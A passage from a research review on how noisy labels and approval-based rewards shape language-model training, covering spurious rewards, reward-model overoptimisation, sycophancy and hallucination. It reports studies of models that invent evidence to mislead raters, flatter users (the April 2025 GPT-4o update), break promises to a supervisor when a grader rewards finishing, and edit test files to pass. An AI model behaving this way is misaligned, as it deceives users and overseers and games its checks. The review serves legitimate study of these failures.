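Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from them. Shao and colleagues looked for an ability the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Those solutions were right much more often than the others. Training made the model write code more often, and with random rewards the share eventually passed 95%. A prompt that made the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training.

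The researchers traced the effect of random rewards to clipping, which limits how far one GRPO update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can rise to 60% before the limit stops it. For a token at 85%, the ceiling would be 102%, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the limit never stops it from rising. Random increases and decreases therefore don't cancel out, and the outputs the model already favored become more likely. When the researchers switched clipping off, whether the model improved depended on chance.

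In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (2025), Lv, Xie and colleagues trained a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, using a correct answer key but reversing the rewards for a random share of the questions, so that every wrong attempt at those questions earned 1 and every right attempt earned 0. With no reversals, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.9%. With 40% of questions reversed, it still reached 72.0%. Training collapsed only at 50%, where the rewards carry no information about which answers are right.

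The model even reached 70.2% when it was rewarded only for phrases such as "first, I need to", regardless of its answer. It later got worse because it kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space. Lv and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly brings out reasoning that a model learned in pretraining. They limited their claim about noise to models that already reason well, because Llama-3.1-8B performed badly with noise.

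### The replies

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. When they gave it the first 60% of each problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer test, the Qwen model's rate was zero.

Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data, such as long random chains of fractions and squares. On these problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced little or no lasting improvement, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. They concluded that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) pursues the same idea by looking inside the model for the switch from reasoning to recall.

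Memorised tests are unlikely to fully explain why random rewards improve accuracy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an intermediate version of OLMo-2, a model from another family, with random rewards. The prompts contained an instruction to solve a maths problem, followed by random tokens instead of the problem. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and in Llama-3.1-8B, which earlier studies had found resistant to such rewards. Gupta and Joshi list clipping, memorised tests and the strength of the original model as competing explanations, and consider the question open.

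Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned the starting scores reported in such papers. They compared them with official and standardised results for the same models, and argued that training should at least beat methods that require none, such as putting a few worked examples in the prompt. If a model scores low at first because of the wrong prompt or format, almost any training will appear to help.

Shao and colleagues have since changed their emphasis, warning in their revised abstract of February 2026 that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models need not reflect any real improvement in capability. Both sides could probably accept that a rise in a model's score after training is poor evidence that its labels were good. The informative comparison is between two models given the same training with different labels.

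### How far the results disagree

That comparison makes the dispute look smaller:

| Training signal | Study | Points lost on MATH-500, compared with correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of questions with reversed rewards | Lv and colleagues | 3.8 |
| Wrong labels, some of them actually right | Shao and colleagues | 5.0 |
| Random rewards | Shao and colleagues | 7.7 |
| Wrong labels, rechecked | Zhu and Kang | 9.0 |
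| Any answer in a box | Shao and colleagues | 15.3 |

Noise reduced accuracy in every case. Lv and colleagues call a loss of 3.8 points small because they compare it with a gain of about 70, while Zhu and Kang call a loss of 9 points destructive because they compare it with what correct labels would have achieved. Zhu and Kang's comparison is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to clean some labels.

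Zhu and Kang say their result differs from that of Shao and colleagues mainly because correct labels were mixed in with the wrong ones. Their figures suggest that this explains only part of the difference. If accuracy falls by about 0.9 points for every 10% of labels that are wrong, removing the 16.4% that were right would lower accuracy by about another 1.5 points, but the two results differ by 4 points. Training length may explain some of the rest. In Zhu and Kang's runs, the model trained on wrong labels peaked at around step 200 and then got worse until training ended at around step 600, while Shao and colleagues stopped at step 300.

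The two teams' results also differ when no wrong labels are involved. In one set of experiments, models rewarded for any boxed answer scored 15.3 points lower than models trained on correct labels. In the other, they did at least as well as models trained on wrong labels, so the gap was no more than about 9 points. Differences of a few points between teams are therefore weak evidence about the effect of labels.

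Gupta and Joshi resolve much of the remaining conflict by separating kinds of noise. If a checker reverses each reward at random with probability $e$, the earlier formula for flipped labels applies, and an answer that deserves a reward of $r$ (1 or 0) gets $e + (1-2e)r$ on average. Subtracting the group's average cancels the constant $e$, so training still moves in the right direction, but at $1-2e$ of full strength, or one fifth when 40% of rewards are reversed. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses a more general version of this factor, $J$, which is the chance of accepting a right answer minus the chance of accepting a wrong one. When $J$ is above zero, noise mainly slows learning. At zero the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse.

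Real training has a limited budget, so slower learning can mean a lower final score. In programming experiments, the model scored 20.8 with a perfect checker. With $J$ at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when the checker mostly erred by rejecting right answers and 14.6 when it mostly erred by accepting wrong ones. The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study often made the more harmful error of accepting wrong answers. If their marks for factual errors had served as rewards, $J$ would have been at most 0.21 for ordinary answers and 0.09 for assertive ones.

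A wrong entry in an answer key is a different kind of error. Suppose 6 of a model's 16 attempts at a problem give the right answer, 42, and 7 give 40. If the key lists 40, training rewards the wrong answer every time the problem comes up, so the error doesn't average out on that problem. It also reinforces the answer the model already gives most often. Systematic mistakes by raters have the same structure, so Zhu and Kang's result is the better guide to their effects.

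A checker's errors can also be tied to a feature the model controls, such as a word or a tone. Gupta and Joshi find that these errors are the most dangerous, because a model can learn to produce the feature and be rewarded for wrong answers even if the checker's overall error rate is low.

### What the last wrong labels are worth

Developers usually have a dataset with a modest share of wrong labels and must decide whether the remaining ones are worth finding. In Zhu and Kang's maths experiments, the first 10% of wrong labels lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, and each further 10% lowered it by about 0.9 points on average. On these figures, no level of noise is safe, and removing the last wrong labels improves accuracy at least as much per label as removing the first. The 1.5-point drop could easily be chance, though, since it amounts to seven or eight problems out of 500.

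Cleaner labels reduce a model's errors only modestly. Suppose a model trained on perfect labels gets 25% of questions wrong. With 10% of its labels wrong, it would get 26.5% of questions wrong, so correcting those labels would eliminate about one error in 18. Even if every label had been wrong, correcting them all would lower the error rate from 34.8% to 25%, eliminating only 28% of the errors. The other errors have causes that perfect labels do not remove, such as problems that are too hard for the model.

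As a dataset gets cleaner, each remaining wrong label takes longer to find. In the database questions, 62% of entries were wrong, so a reviewer would find an error every 1.6 questions on average. In a dataset where 5% are wrong, it would take 20. If each correction helps the model roughly equally, the gain per hour of checking is about 12 times smaller. A developer might still do the checking where mistakes are serious, as in medicine, but would need a quick way to guess which labels to check.

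### Noise in preference labels

Some feedback comes from answer keys, but most human labels are still comparisons between answers. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) reports an early controlled test with comparison labels. The researchers used a small model, with 770 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and to answer as a helpful assistant. For each prompt the model wrote eight answers, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. A much larger reward model, trained on human preferences, picked the better answer in each pair, and the researchers treated its choices as correct. They then corrupted a chosen share of these labels, trained the small model with DPO, and counted how often the reward model preferred the small model's new answers to its old ones.

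When less than 30% of the labels were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little when 45% of labels were wrong, but was harmful at 50%. It made no significant difference whether the errors were spread evenly or were more common among pairs of similar quality.

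In this experiment, unlike Zhu and Kang's, the last remaining wrong labels mattered least. This may be partly because the measure was a win rate, which records how often the new answer beats the old one but not by how much. A model that has improved a lot can therefore lose some of its gains and still win almost as often. The noise was also milder, because the researchers did not simulate mistakes that all raters share. The judge was a model trained on human preferences, so it could not penalise false statements that people like.

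Filtering out labels the system had little confidence in helped with some kinds of noise, but stronger penalties for drifting from the starting model did not repair the damage.

Lv and colleagues later ran a comparable test with a larger model and ordinary requests for help. They trained three versions of the model, each against a reward model that agreed with human labels 85%, 75% or 65% of the time, and had GPT-4o compare their responses to 200 prompts. The 85% version beat the 75% version only 4 percentage points more often than it lost, a margin of eight prompts that may be due to chance. Its margin over the 65% version was 25 points.

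The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels, because the researchers made the weaker reward models by training them less. Those models also scored most answers near the middle of the scale, which gives a weaker signal even when the ranking is right. Adding a small bonus for reasoning phrases whenever the 65% model gave a low score cut the margin from 25 points to 8 without making the labels more accurate.

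A study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found a sharper threshold when AI judges supplied the rewards. Training made the model worse when the judges were right at most 81% of the time and improved it when they were right at least 92% of the time. The 75% and 81% figures are not comparable, because the first measures agreement with a preference and the second measures how often a judge is right about an answer.

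Newer work on noisy preferences, such as that of Pan and colleagues and *Beyond Binary Preferences*, often evaluates only the reward model. The results are useful for building reward models, but it would take a separate experiment to find out whether a language model trained against those models states fewer falsehoods.

### More labels or better ones

A developer can make up for wrong labels by collecting more labels if the errors are random, but not if labelers share the same mistakes. By the earlier formula for near-equal answers, 10,000 labels with 10% reversed at random carry as much information as 6,400 perfect ones. Correcting the 1,000 wrong labels would therefore help as much as collecting about 5,600 more of the same quality.

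In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, training on a single problem with a correct label raised the Qwen model's score by 26.0 points, compared with 29.1 for the full answer key. This result is better evidence of how much ability the model already had than of how few labels training needs. Random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points, so most of the gain had nothing to do with the label, and the one-problem method often brought no improvement on other families of models.

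In the database experiment, 372 of the 600 original labels were wrong and were replaced with right ones. The gain of 5.7 to 12.1 points therefore combines the benefits of removing wrong labels and adding right ones. A developer who only deleted the wrong labels would get just the first benefit and would have 228 questions left. Many automatic cleaning methods delete suspect labels because they cannot supply the right answer, so their gains may be smaller than this experiment suggests.

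Which labels a developer checks also matters. Gupta and Joshi describe a set of programming tasks whose tests accepted some wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs. But those errors had raised the model's score in training by 8.4 points while hardly changing its accuracy on new problems, so the repair would mostly have made the training score less inflated.

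Targeting had a clearer benefit in a study where researchers trained a model on its own most common answers. This method needs no human labels, but it can collapse when training reinforces the model's mistakes. Adding correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when they picked the same number at random.

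## How training on approval rewards answers that only look right

Premise 5 is that a model learns to give correct answers rather than answers that raters mistake for correct. In the experiments with answer keys, a correct label was the right answer, so training on correct labels rewarded accuracy. Most human feedback records which answer somebody preferred, and people can come to prefer a model's answers more often without the model getting more questions right.

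### Correctness, approval and the trained score

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, separate three quantities:

- Correctness is whether the answer is right. Establishing it may take several experts with no time limit.
- Approval is whether a person with limited time accepts the answer.
- The trained score is the number that training pushes up. It is usually a reward model's prediction of approval.

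Developers tend to notice when the score rises but approval does not. Wen and colleagues mention a 2017 summarisation model that scored well on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, by writing barely readable summaries. Developers find it much harder to notice when the score and approval rise together while correctness stays the same, because the people checking the model like its answers.

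Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions it gets. Raters accept its right answers 90% of the time. Some of its wrong answers are plain, and raters accept those 30% of the time. Others are polished, with a confident tone and an invented source, and raters accept those 70% of the time. At first, one wrong answer in ten is polished. Training then changes the mix:

1. Raters compare pairs of answers. When both are wrong, they usually prefer the polished one.
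2. The reward model learns to give higher scores to confident answers with sources, because those features predict the raters' choices.
3. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question. If it doesn't know the answer, they may all be wrong, but one of them still scores highest, and training makes answers like it more likely.
4. After many rounds, nine wrong answers in ten are polished.

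| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 50% | 50% |
| Answers that raters approve | 62% | 78% |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 34% | 66% |

The labels in step 1 aren't necessarily mistakes. Even a careful expert might prefer the better written of two wrong answers, so filtering out wrong labels wouldn't remove such labels.

Polished answers win approval in part because raters trust assertive ones. Another reason is that raters often see only part of what a model did. *When your AIs deceive you* points out that these raters can overestimate how well the model did and give more positive feedback than the work deserves. For example, if an AI agent hides an error message, its program will seem to have run without trouble.

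### Overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the best-known measurements of how a trained score diverges from what it is meant to represent. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. They treated its scores as the truth and called them gold scores. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores.

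At first, the trained score and the gold score both rose. Then the gold score fell while the trained score kept rising, which the researchers call overoptimisation.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the language model's probabilities have moved from their starting point. Writing $d$ for its square root, they found that the gold score $R$ followed one formula for best-of-$n$ sampling, where the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one:

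$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score rises early on, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the gains shrink. Their values depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and then declines.

The KL divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With illustrative values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.25 for $\beta$, the gold score would change as follows:

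| Answers to choose from ($n$) | Distance ($d$) | Gold score ($R$) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Picking the highest-scoring of 60,000 answers would therefore give a worse result than picking the highest-scoring of 16. The researchers chose the first formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

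All the labels in this experiment were correct by the gold model's standard. Overoptimisation still happened, because a reward model trained on a limited sample has to extrapolate to answers outside it, and those scores can be wrong. So even perfect curation would not guarantee premise 5.

More labels did help. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, but above that, gold scores improved as the data grew. Using four times as many labels brought a substantial benefit, while training on the same labels four times brought none.

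Gao and colleagues also explain why the gold score falls instead of just levelling off. Suppose the trained score equals the gold score plus independent random error, with both following a bell curve. Each extra point of trained score then brings, on average, this much extra gold score:

$$\frac{\text{variance of gold score}}{\text{variance of gold score} + \text{variance of error}}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. That fraction can be small but never negative, so random error of this kind can shrink the gains from optimisation but can't cause the decline. Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The researchers had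 seen models trained this way write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

One remedy is to collect fresh labels on the model's new answers and train a new reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same distance $d$ into $k$ rounds of reinforcement learning adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. If $\beta$ is 0.25 and $d$ is 4, four rounds would add about 1.4 points.

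But the gold score in these experiments stands for the raters' judgment, not the truth, so the curves only show the gap between the trained score and approval. Gao and colleagues say their setup can't capture cases where labels differ from what people really want. They mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it were grasping a ball. New labels from the same raters wouldn't have corrected this, because those raters judged the grasp by how it looked.

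### What later work found

The pattern also appears in methods such as DPO that train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods well. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports overoptimisation across training methods and model sizes, sometimes before a model has gone through its training data once.

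A decline is not inevitable, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is always too high by the same amount. Such a score still ranks every pair of answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm, however many there are. The same paper describes work by Khalaf and colleagues on choosing among a model's answers, in which quality can also improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the score's errors favour the kind of answer that optimisation selects for.

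It is still unclear how many labels a developer needs to postpone the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit scaling law for it.

### An experiment with human raters

Wen and colleagues tested the gap between approval and correctness by having people judge a model's answers, before and after RLHF, on two tasks for which the researchers already knew the right answers.

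In the reading task, the model got a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, chose between two possible answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests (34 on average) supplied with the problem.

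The researchers tried three trained scores:

- For reading, a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments. An earlier project had collected these verdicts without a time limit.
- Also for reading, a reward model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
- For programming, a pass on the two easiest tests. A pilot study had shown that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own.

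The programming score predicted people's verdicts almost as well as another person's verdicts did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts, so whether a program passed two easy tests predicted approval better than whether it worked.

For the evaluation, the researchers recruited 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers, and 10 university students with Python experience to judge the programs. The researchers had dropped 10 other candidates from each group after a trial round. Raters had three minutes for each reading answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

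| Trained score | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts without time limit | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first case, raters ended up wrong more than half the time.

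The last column gives the raters' false positive rate. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the score, made more mistakes with the trained model, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people. Raters also tried at least as hard with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension answers from both versions, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

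The raters' written comments help explain the result. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. The original model also sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which alerted raters that something was wrong. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the invented evidence looked relevant. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing.

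The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so raters relied more on their own tests. Its faulty programs often passed all of those tests. One passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but raters could easily see its mistake because the code was well organised.

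Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong answers with a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had detected planted sabotage in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than chance on these wrong answers.

### Training on true correctness

In a further experiment (Appendix B), Wen and colleagues replaced the trained score with a reward for correctness. The reading model earned this reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing all the tests. People then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions for each task.

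This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell. The false positive rate increased much less than it had with the imitation scores. On the reading task, training improved the model's choices but not its explanations, so the raters often said they were unsure. On the programming task, the raters became more confident, and their confidence matched the actual correctness of the answers more closely.

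This is useful evidence about premise 5 because only the source of the reward changed. It also shows that a developer who judged the reading models by approval might have rejected the more accurate one.

### What the critics found

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reports serious problems in the code for the reading task. During training, the program kept only about the first tenth of a typical passage. According to a check with GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage, only the question, the two answers and the argument.

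A reward model that isn't given the passage can't check whether an argument about it is true, so it can learn only what a good argument sounds like. The language model usually couldn't have found the right answer. In the critics' rerun of the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version of the experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave the whole passage to both Llama and the reward model, and had Llama reason before choosing. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

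Wen and colleagues' first reward model learned from verdicts that people gave without a time limit, and raters were still misled more often afterwards. This original result is weaker evidence than it may seem that careful feedback doesn't prevent the problem, because the people who gave those verdicts had not read the whole passage and relied on other aids that the reward model lacked. However careful they were, the reward model could not learn from evidence it did not receive.

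Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an earlier version of the critique. They said that many companies still have to shorten texts during training, even if the largest laboratories don't. They also said they had withheld the passage on purpose, because real raters rarely have time to check an answer against a long article. The original paper hadn't mentioned shortening the texts or deliberately withholding the passage.

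The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and did not have people judge the results. They attribute the problem entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests suggests otherwise. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy no longer fell as the trained score rose. But it stayed close to chance, and a rising score with flat accuracy is roughly what Wen and colleagues had reported.

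The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But the critics wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect in programming.

Both language models also had only 7 billion parameters, and nobody seems to have published a full replication with human raters and a current model. More capable models can answer more questions correctly, so they have fewer occasions to bluff, but their bluffs may also be more convincing.

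Together, the original study and the critique suggest that premise 5 holds when the rater or reward model can tell whether an answer is right and the model being trained can find the right answer. When either condition fails, training improves the model's arguments instead of its accuracy. Human raters often can't tell whether an answer is right. A rater with three minutes to read a long article can't judge the answer much better than a reward model without the article.

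### Sycophancy before 2025

Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear instead of the truth, is the best-known way for approval and correctness to diverge in ordinary conversation. Suppose a user writes, "I know I have to wait 24 hours before I report my brother missing. What should I do until then?" An agreeable answer would be to ring his friends and get some rest, but the correct answer is that the rule doesn't exist. A user or rater who believes in the rule will probably give the agreeable answer the better mark.

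*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of the subject. According to Wen and colleagues' summary, a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic, and people sometimes approved flawed answers because the answers were sycophantic. The main experiments used natural prompts, but in the test of whether the model could mislead people, the researchers had told it to deceive them, so that test doesn't show what an ordinary model would do unprompted.

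Anthropic, citing this work, describes the exploitation of biases in reward models as a known issue in frontier models and a contributor to sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said that besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

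The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company decided to trust the users' response over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong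 decision.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it knew something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour, including hallucination, block a release even when user trials look good. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress.

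### Why more feedback made the model worse

The clicks came from real users, and there were presumably plenty of them. The users didn't have to be careless or dishonest for this feedback to cause problems. Someone who clicks thumbs-up on an answer they enjoyed has reported their opinion accurately. The problem is treating that report as evidence that the answer was good for them, or true.

Adding a signal also changes the weight of the others. Take the question about the missing brother, and suppose the main reward signal scores the correct answer 0.3 points above the agreeable one, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeable answer 0.6 points higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight of $w$ and the main signal the rest, the correct answer's total lead is

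$$0.3\,(1-w) - 0.6\,w$$

With a weight of 20% on the thumbs signal, the correct answer scores 0.12 points higher than the agreeable one. With a weight of 40%, it scores 0.06 points lower, and training starts to favour the agreeable answer. Collecting more clicks would not change which answer users prefer. Removing accidental clicks might even make the problem worse, since random clicks shrink the agreeable answer's lead in thumbs ratings.

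The user trial had the same weakness as the training signal. In such trials, OpenAI measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn more approval should do well in a trial that measures approval. The expert testers were useful because they judged the model by something other than approval, even though they couldn't say exactly what was wrong.

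OpenAI's explanation is tentative, and the company published no experiment that removed one change at a time. User feedback probably helped to make the model more sycophantic, but OpenAI didn't report how many more false statements the update produced. Chandna and colleagues, who doubt that we can learn much about standard RLHF from Wen's experiment, accept that training on users' feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products. They sensibly distinguish this from training on paid raters' judgments. A paid rater has instructions and usually no personal stake in the answer, while a user who has just described a plan may well want to hear that it is good.

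### When a model follows its grader

A model could also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and producing it. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, which in reinforcement learning today is usually software. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this strategy reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an honest one behave identically whenever the grader rewards honesty.

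The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, got around this by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the model on different sets of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One set said that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the reverse. The documents never described how an AI model behaves, so the copies had no example to imitate.

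Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could keep the promise or break it to finish the task.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

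The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would earn a reward. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then predicted that the grader would run tests and mark an unfinished task as failed, and it broke its promise. The researchers selected that transcript as an illustration, but a task about falsifying records showed a similar pattern.

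They also tested beliefs about harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The model's tendency to side with the grader against users or developers grew on average over four stages of training and 14 sets of tasks. Its choices between other pairs, such as users and developers, changed much less.

Deliberately rewarding a model for cheating had a larger effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. On one question of style, changing this version's beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

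The main result comes from a single training run on mostly short tasks, using an older model that did not get the safety training that normally follows. The method also assumes that training on invented documents changes only the intended beliefs. But there is related evidence from newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

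All of these graders were automatic, so the results are not direct evidence about human raters. But they do show a limit to what better labels can do. Correcting the labels makes reward-seeking and honest models behave more alike in training, because giving the right answer becomes the best way to score well. The two may still behave differently on questions that the grader scores wrongly or that the model treats as ungraded.

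## Guessing, admitting ignorance and questions nobody rated

Premise 6 is that better feedback also makes models more accurate on questions nobody rated. InstructGPT's reward model learned from rankings on 33,000 prompts, while users can ask about any person, place, drug or law. Better labels can substantially lower the overall error rate only if they change something general about the model.

Correcting a model on one fact doesn't teach it unrelated facts. A corrected label on the 24-hour rule for missing-person reports, for example, doesn't teach it when a particular novelist was born. A habit such as admitting ignorance could carry over to any subject, but accurate labels don't necessarily teach that habit, and some scoring methods teach the model to guess instead.

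The best-known explanation comes from Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang. OpenAI released their paper "Why Language Models Hallucinate" in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. They argue that pretraining produces false statements even when the training text is true, especially about facts that appear in it only once, and that later training fails to remove these errors because the usual scoring rewards guessing.

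### Why true text still produces false statements

Kalai and colleagues start by linking the ability to write valid statements to the ability to recognise them. Imagine a quiz that mixes true statements with plausible false ones in equal numbers and asks which are which. Any language model can take it, because the model assigns a probability to every statement. Count a statement as "judged valid" if its probability is above one divided by the number of possible errors. The model's error rate when writing is then tied to its error rate on the quiz:

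$$\text{writing errors} \ge 2 \times \text{quiz errors} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements and $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it classifies as valid and their share of the training text.

Suppose a model was not trained on a certain person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cutoff is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, so the model classifies them all as invalid. That is correct for the wrong dates but not for the true one, which makes up half the quiz. With $\delta$ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 99.7%, the same rate as picking a date at random.

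A model that answers "I don't know" to everything avoids all these errors, but its $\delta$ is large, because the training text does state birthdays. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, since it penalises probabilities that don't match the text, so these errors are a by-product of doing pretraining well. Later training doesn't have to match the text, which is why the four researchers reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a database of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, though few people would want it as an assistant.

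### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling and grammar from examples and apply them to new sentences because they follow patterns. For facts without such patterns, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species caught only once, about a fifth of the next catch will probably belong to new species. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear only once, the text will lack about 20% of the birthdays that people ask about, provided the questions follow the same mix as the text.

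The exact result is weaker than this rule of thumb. With $N$ training examples, it subtracts three terms from the share of one-off facts:

$$\frac{2}{|E|} + \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} + \delta$$

If 20% of facts are one-offs and $\delta$ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% with 100 million examples but about 8% with one million.

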